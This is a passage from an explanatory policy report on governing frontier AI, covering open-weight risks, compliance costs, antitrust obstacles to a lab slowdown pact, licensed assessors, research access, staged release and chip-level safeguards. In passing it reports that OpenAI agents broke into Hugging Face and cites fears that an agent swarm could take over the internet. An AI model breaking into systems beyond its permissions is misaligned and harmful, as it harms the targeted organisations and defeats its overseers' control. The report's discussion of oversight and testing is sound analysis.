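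In biology, a more promising safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist harmful retraining far better than models whose developers add safeguards later, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also describes large reductions in knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but notes that one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective and that a successful method also removed many harmless documents. A user who already has the missing information can also give it to the model later.

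Filtering training data is a much less obvious solution for hacking, because attacking and defending a system require largely the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws would be of little use to the hospital's security team. But few people outside specialised laboratories need detailed help making a virus more dangerous. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model with strong security skills while leaving the most dangerous parts of virology out of its training data.

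Some defences work whichever model an attacker has. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep offline copies of their records. Tse and colleagues count such measures as part of society's resilience and argue that whether a model is too dangerous to publish can depend on how well prepared society is.

### When the developer is in another country

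Most of the duties described so far depend on a government that can enforce them. *Red Lines* (2026), another CNAS study, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, and calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security. The United States can punish these companies by restricting their trade, but it can't inspect their laboratories or easily make them delay a release. The EU's rules cover any model on its market, wherever the developer is, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe.

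China's government has supported open models but may be reconsidering. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that Beijing was weighing the security risks against its innovation strategy, and that analysts thought regulation might soon change. According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on model developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. This is only guidance, and a list of prohibited uses will not deter someone who already plans to break the law.

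Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese companies may be taking these risks more seriously. According to Axios, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety reasons for delaying the release of weights. Concordia later wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge. Two weeks is also much shorter than the months that many organisations need to repair their systems. Still, the delay is a precedent that other Chinese labs could follow and extend.

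Export controls on chips can delay the next model, but they don't affect those already released. Suppose a Chinese lab's model is six months behind the frontier when it comes out, and the frontier keeps moving steadily. If the lab releases a successor after six months, its best open model will be at most a year behind. If shortages of computing power stretch the wait for a successor to a year, as Moonshot expects if it loses all access to American chips overseas, the model will be 18 months behind by the time the successor arrives. Defenders would gain time, provided no other lab released a better open model in the meantime. But clinics and small businesses that use open models for ordinary work would also have to wait longer for better ones.

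A ban on using Chinese models would do less to prevent misuse because, as Amodei argued in July, the businesses that obey it are unlikely to be the attackers. Under such a ban, Hugging Face could not legally have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. The better reason for a ban is that a foreign model might contain hidden flaws or loyalties. A government could reduce much of that danger by keeping such models out of the armed forces and power grids, while still letting small businesses use them for tasks like answering emails.

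According to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), the White House was also drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese sides in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework. This might reduce Chinese companies' influence and income abroad, but it would hurt countries that depend on cheap Chinese models and cannot afford American ones.

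A government can regulate domestic companies that host or deploy foreign models more easily than it can regulate the foreign developers. It could require a cloud company to test a Chinese model before offering it to customers, and to filter and log its use afterwards. This would protect ordinary users and ensure that someone was watching for abuse on those services. But if the rules were too burdensome, customers might download the weights and run the model themselves without monitoring.

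None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. China's government could stop it, and has reason to, because attackers could use the model against Chinese hospitals and banks. If it did, American companies would lose their main source of open models, and Beijing would decide who could use the best ones.

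## Do safety rules protect the largest companies from competition?

Tests, audits and incident reports cost money, and the largest companies can afford them most easily. Critics therefore suspect that AI safety rules will shut out smaller competitors, and some think the leading labs support the rules for that reason. This suspicion combines three worries: the rules may cost small companies proportionally more, large companies may shape them to suit themselves, and rivals may use safety as a reason to stop competing with each other. An exemption for small companies could solve the cost problem but would not address the other two.

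### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

If a law cost every AI developer $10 million a year in testing staff, auditors and lawyers, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. A developer with $20 million would spend half, and would probably have to sell itself to a larger company or stop training models.

In general, a company's burden as a share of its revenue is

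*b* = *F* / *R* + *v*,

where *F* is the fixed cost of complying, *R* is revenue, and *v* covers the costs that grow in step with the business. Only *F* favours large companies. Writing a safety framework costs roughly the same for a company of any size, so it belongs in *F*. Monitoring belongs mostly in *v*, because a company that trains ten times as much has about ten times as much to monitor. If OpenAI's new monitoring really does use 20% more computing power, that cost gives OpenAI little advantage over a smaller lab that does the same.

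Lawmakers can spare small companies the fixed cost by setting a revenue threshold, as California did for most of its duties. This is what a threshold of $500 million would do to the invented $10 million burden:

| Developer's revenue | Burden without a threshold | Burden with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | None |
| $499 million | 2% | None |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

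The threshold spares the smallest developer but may discourage the one earning $499 million from growing, because earning another $2 million would add $10 million in costs. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some American companies invested less and paid out more cash, apparently to stay under a similar limit. These companies could put off part of a strict accounting law while outsiders' shares in them were worth less than $75 million.

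A threshold also doesn't help the developer with $600 million in revenue, which pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue for compliance as the $20 billion company does. This developer is more likely than a start-up to challenge the leaders. Still, 1.7% of revenue is small compared with what it would have to spend on chips, so compliance alone would rarely decide whether it could compete.

Some burdens of safety rules are hard to quantify. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who feared that the audits in June's draft federal law would put developers' trade secrets at risk. A young company whose main asset is one technique has more to lose from a leak than a company with thousands of customers.

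Official cost estimates are available for a different part of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. A supporting study by Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for checking its own work, would also pay a fixed cost of €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is more than the typical system is worth, so it might deter a company selling only one system but would matter little to a company selling a hundred. Testing a frontier model is a far bigger job, and its cost can't be estimated from these figures.

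Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that a rule covering companies of every size can favour the largest. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites as the law came into force in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. Janssen and colleagues found a more drastic effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and launches of new ones fell by half.

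The worry about compliance costs is well founded for rules without thresholds, but much weaker for the American frontier laws, which put most of their duties on companies that can easily pay. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) takes a similar view of Anthropic's proposed safety tests. A rich lab could afford the tests more easily than a small open-source team, but Anthropic would exempt smaller developers, which the firm calls "the right structure". The firm adds that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

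David Sacks, the White House adviser, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. The enormous cost of developing a jet explains much of this concentration, as the cost of computing power does in AI. Safety certification makes developing a jet even more expensive.

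### Who writes the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, partly to keep newcomers out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics make the same argument about open weights, since closed labs gain if new rules make it harder for competitors to publish models.

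Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The interviewees mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others, rather than strict rules that protect large companies from competition. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten thought companies had too much influence over academic research. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common regulatory capture is. But they make it hard to treat a company's support for strict rules as proof of capture, because many companies would profit more from having no rules.

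Critics saw both dangers in the same bill. NetChoice thought the audits in the June draft were too aggressive, while the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have blocked state laws, according to the Washington Examiner.

AI companies and investors have put money into both sides of the argument. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI. It started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In a June essay, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own legislative proposals. The campaign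 against strict rules started with five times as much money as Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which suggests that the leading companies don't all see regulation as a way to shut out competitors. Still, $20 million is a lot for one company to spend on politics, and it buys Anthropic influence over the details of regulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed different bills in Massachusetts. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and would let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

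A rule may be good even if a company profits from it. In the 1980s DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It came to support international limits while developing substitutes, which gave it a commercial reason to want the old chemicals gone. The limits were still right, and the ozone layer is recovering.

A useful way to judge a safety rule is to ask whether people with nothing to gain from it would choose it, and whether a milder rule would work as well. A requirement to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, does fairly well by these standards because it depends on what a model can do, not on who sells it. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw their models would do badly because it would ban open weights even for harmless models. Once a rule is in force, it is probably working if serious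 incidents become rarer and new developers keep appearing, but it is mostly protecting existing companies if incidents continue while newcomers disappear.

Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed. It supported the tougher Massachusetts bill, which would bind Anthropic itself, and it wants exemptions for small developers. But the bill it circulated privately in October was weaker than its public proposal and would have overridden some state laws. That looks more like the capture Wei's interviewees feared than the kind Sacks described.

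### Slowing down together

An agreement among rivals to slow down would spare a lab the losses of slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be used to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026), in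 *Open letters about AI development*.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

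Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to stop training models. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging".

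### Why a safety pact might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Labs that agreed to release weaker models or delay releases would be limiting what their customers could buy, much as oil producers do when they agree to pump less.

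An agreement between companies not to compete may be illegal under US antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price for new work, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that companies cannot justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

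Governments have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. In both cases companies allegedly agreed to make their products less clean, whereas the AI labs would be agreeing to make theirs safer. But the engineers lost their case even though they, too, said they were protecting the public.

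Much depends on what the labs agree to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust (competition) law may deter labs from trying them.

| What rivals agree to do | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new attack | Very little, if they leave out prices and product plans | Low |
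| Test each other's models | They may learn about unreleased products | Moderate |
| Adopt a common safety standard | It may exclude smaller companies | Moderate |
| Delay releases or limit training | Customers wait longer for better products | High |

Even low-risk kinds of cooperation between AI developers have made company lawyers nervous. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame the lack of cooperation on their lawyers' antitrust worries. The labs have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect rivals who distil their models. But they weren't sure how much they could lawfully share, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. This example also shows why regulators are wary of cooperation, since catching distillers protects the labs' revenue as well as the public.

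### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a slower pace and matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" or new laws before starting. The two men may disagree less than it seems, because a lab can let in outside evaluators without making an agreement with its rivals, though limiting how fast they all train would require one.

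An American waiver would not protect the labs in Europe either. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies would have nobody there to ask for a waiver.

Official reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In that article, the companies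 are seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei described his waiver differently.

Outside critics also objected to the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

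A slowdown might not suit the leader, though. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, the company with the best model may pull further ahead each month, and it would lose the most from a limit on that process. If progress comes mainly from buying more chips, a slowdown would let the leader stay ahead for longer. Amodei thinks AI is already driving the progress, so on his own view Anthropic would be giving something up by slowing down.

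### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They are asking for an order to stop the alleged coordination and for triple damages, which the Sherman Act allows.

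According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' approving replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation.

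A company can praise a rival's proposal without agreeing to it, and Amodei had said that part of his plan needed the government's help. The subscribers' best evidence in the lawsuit probably comes from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI's work with the other two labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun weeks earlier. The subscribers would still have to show what the companies agreed to, and that it harmed competition. By early December the press had reported no ruling. Whatever the court decides, a company's lawyers may now advise it not to ask publicly whether cooperation is legal, in case someone uses the question against it.

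### What antitrust experts recommend

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies that slow down together for safety need special protection. Most of the experts, whose answers appear in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the big developers had already shown that they would not protect the public on their own, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. One expert was troubled by letting regulators weigh safety against competition at all, because if safety can excuse a cartel, other worthy causes might too.

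Several commentators have suggested that AI companies use business review letters. Companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. A letter can cover one specific project, such as joint testing for biological risks, without changing the law for everyone. It also leaves a public record of what the companies said they would do. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than people might assume from the debate over an antitrust waiver (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

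The companies currently have little general guidance on working together. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, partly because they no longer reflected the case law. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). New guidelines could clarify that companies may share warnings about attacks but may not share release dates.

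Congress could also write a limited antitrust exemption, which Lawfare suggests modelling on the one that already lets companies share information about cyber threats. A July 2026 Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would create an exemption for work on AI security. The threats it lists include stolen weights, hidden backdoors and systematic querying to distil a model. Closed labs could therefore use the exemption to act together against companies that copy their models, including some that publish open-weight models.

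A law that set the pace would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government and not a private agreement. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when it is meant to hurt competitors. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. But if the leading labs helped write those limits, they could choose ones that preserved their lead. Wei and co-authors recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for outside researchers, so that officials do not have to rely on the companies' advice.

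## Can companies carry safety duties without holding the power to decide alone?

Officials who cannot test a model have to rely on its developer to tell them what it can do. Several proposals would end that dependence by giving someone else part of the developer's job, such as judging whether a model is safe, studying how it works or deciding when to publish it. Governments and companies have tried a few of these proposals, in AI or in other industries, but most are untried.

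### Licensed private assessors

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023) propose that governments license private organisations to regulate AI. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark co-founded Anthropic after they first published the idea in 2019. They think legislators write technical rules too slowly to keep up with AI. The usual remedy is to leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will follow the standards. This worked for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that explosions should be prevented, but it works badly for questions that voters disagree about, such as what counts as fair treatment of job applicants.

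In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every car company has to hire one. The regulators work out how to achieve the result and compete for customers on cost and efficiency. Competing on leniency is risky, because a regulator can lose its licence if its customers miss the government's target.

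For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, open or closed, had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. These companies attack a model to find out what it can be made to do. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The group would refine its criteria as it learned more.

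China already sets numerical targets of this kind. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The rules behind it include political censorship, so the list of forbidden questions is a poor example for democracies. But the standard sets how many mistaken refusals are acceptable, a decision Anthropic made by itself for Claude Fable 5.

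### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would apply a version of this idea to the largest developers. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology.

The developer would have to give the assessor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The public would get a redacted version of the report.

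An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had recommended the right repairs and the developer had ignored them. It would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. That immunity might persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would leave losing the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

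The commerce secretary, not the assessor, would have the power to stop a release. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The developer could then ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. The developer could also challenge a final order in court. Anthropic had no such hearing when the government took its models offline in June.

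The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make an order like the one in June harder to repeat, but not impossible. Officials could give a different reason, such as espionage. Courts could also review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the final order was issued.

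The bill departs from Hadfield and Clark's idea in one respect. Officials would approve the assessor's methods, but the assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and therefore how much danger the whole country should accept. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide such questions and leave only the technical work to private bodies.

### Should developers pay their own assessors?

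Under both proposals, the developer hires and pays the organisation that judges it. This arrangement can go wrong, as it did in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. In an experiment, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

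The temptation could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier labs. If four assessors shared five clients, most would have only one and would lose all their income if that client left. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying auditors' pay to the results of the yearly compliance check, but it leaves officials to set the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors. The bill itself would not stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a more lenient licensed one.

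Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that because there are so few labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which would have to start from nothing. Hadfield and Clark reply that governments struggle to recruit top engineers and are bad at inventing new testing tools. For now Khan seems to have the stronger case, because Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI already test frontier models, while the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors do not exist yet.

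But government testing needs enough staff. Khan was reviewing a plan OpenAI published in June that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore delay developers slightly without protecting anyone.

A government that both tests models and can ban them also combines two powers that separate companies used to hold. One compromise would be to follow Gujarat's example. Developers would pay a levy, and a public body would use it to pay private assessors and assign them to developers. If the levy rose with revenue, it would also reduce what Khan calls the "tollbooth", the cost of audits and tests that a start-up faces just as it reaches the frontier. The scheme would stop the leading labs from being the sole judges of their own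 safety, though it would not create a new rival to them.

### Research access that a company cannot withdraw

Assessors answer the questions their licence covers. Independent researchers can ask different ones, but most need the developer's permission. Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that labs that invite outsiders in still decide who comes, when, what they may study and how much becomes public. OpenAI's pilot with four outside evaluators has rules on publication, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and can end the arrangement.

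The European Union has a different system for large social networks and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers who want a platform's internal data to study risks to society can apply to a national regulator under the Digital Services Act. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, but it can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets. Regulators have shown some willingness to enforce researchers' rights. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing access to its public data. A similar law for AI could let a regulator decide which researchers may study a closed model.

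Researchers also need protection from the developers' own rules, because an attempt to break a model's safeguards looks much like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith.

Giving researchers deeper access to a model creates more ways for it to leak. Those who study its internal calculations may need to work with the weights, and one stolen copy would end the developer's control over it. Keeping the work on secure machines reduces that risk. Researchers can also publish the problems they find but cannot make a developer fix them, so their work is most useful when a regulator or an assessor can act on it.

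### A research commons and publicly owned AI

In June 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its hidden limit on Fable 5, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic's real mistake was to assume "the decision was theirs to make". He wants a "research commons" where academics and others could work at the frontier without joining a lab. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund its own computing power, state-of-the-art models and well-paid staff.

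Asawa and Gonzalez, who thank Konwinski for his comments, make a similar proposal. They stress that public-interest institutions could help regulators by training neutral experts. Officials have few to consult, because nearly everyone who understands how to build the best models works for a company that builds them. Such an institution would not need to publish every model. They compare this arrangement with the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions.

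Funding is the obvious problem for a commons. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and accepts that a commons would never match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes scarcity would push researchers towards better designs, and DeepSeek's unusually efficient training of V3 offers some support for this. But labs such as OpenAI also started with public-spirited aims, and Asawa and Gonzalez think the cost of research drove them to seek profit. They want funders to guarantee support permanently, but no legislature can really promise that.

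Neither proposal settles who would run the commons. If the commons built a model that could find flaws in hospital software, its directors would have to decide who could use it, as Anthropic did. They would have less commercial reason to favour themselves, but an applicant they refused might be no better off.

The United States already has a small version of the idea. In January 2024 its National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contribute some of these resources. The programme spreads access to AI, but because it relies on donations from these companies, it is not in a strong position to criticise them.

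Governments can also own models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, along with its code and details of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, about a sixteenth of the American threshold for a frontier model. Switzerland controls this model and anyone can inspect it, but it does not compete with the best models.

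California's SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only once the legislature funds it. Public ownership makes a developer answerable to voters and, in most democracies, to courts and auditors, but it also gives the state a powerful system that it could abuse. Switzerland reduced that danger by leaving development to universities. A single national project under a president's control would increase it, which is one reason the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups advises against centralising frontier development.

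### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can move a model gradually from closed to open as evidence of its safety accumulates. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models fully open. If a model exceeded a set level of danger but would still help science, researchers with suitable credentials could apply to download the weights, much as they now apply for health records from UK Biobank. Others could run experiments in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

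The companies' own tiered access differs from the system Özcan and colleagues propose mainly in who sets the levels. Companies set their own, but Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk in its closed model Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking.

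Restricted downloads have a poor record. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to copy. Careful vetting helps less than one might expect when many people hold the file. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

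If each of 500 recipients independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. Restricting downloads therefore mostly delays wider access, as Z.ai did by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A sandbox is safer because users have no file to leak, but whoever runs it can watch their work and refuse them access.

No American authority currently requires developers to release models in stages. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the government's voluntary review of frontier models apparently did not cover open-weight ones. The White House did not plan to publish the review framework, so outsiders could not confirm this.

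An article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews should cover open-weight models, and that governments should ban those that fail. It answers the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban by arguing that gun bans make people safer even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is fair for a domestic company that has not yet released its model, since a government can stop the release, but much weaker for a model already in circulation.

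### Legal protection in return for safety

A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets set conditions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, to protect developers of low-risk open models, such as educational tools, when other people misuse them. Riskier models would presumably get less protection. The proposal would help small teams that might otherwise be afraid to publish.

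*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, develop standards, tests and monitoring for the leading labs, and compete to find better ways of governing AI. A developer that chose to join and met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its AI.

Protection from lawsuits weakens a developer's reason to wait when a model looks dangerous, so the safety conditions have to make up for that. If they are lax, victims of misuse lose their compensation and get little extra safety in return. A developer that could choose its own certifier would also have a strong incentive to look for a lenient one.

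The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a different reward, protection from antitrust law, for labs that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The protection would let labs cooperate on safety and against distillation. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Competition among the companies hosting it would push the price of using it towards the cost of computing.

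This is one of the few designs in which the leading labs would give up some control in return for help with safety. Much would depend on what counts as "capable", since a lab would want to publish the weakest model that qualified. The offer also works only if the labs want the protection enough, and a lab that thinks it can already cooperate legally, as OpenAI seems to, has little reason to accept it.

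### Safeguards built into chips

Someone who runs a copied model in private can ignore a licence or an assessor but still needs chips. Only a few companies make the best ones, so Gomes wants to build some safeguards into the hardware.

A proposed design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules. The second processor could issue a signed statement, for example that a training run had used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model or the data. Checking such a statement is called attestation. The chip's owner, a government or a group of countries might set the rules, which could change over time.

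Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

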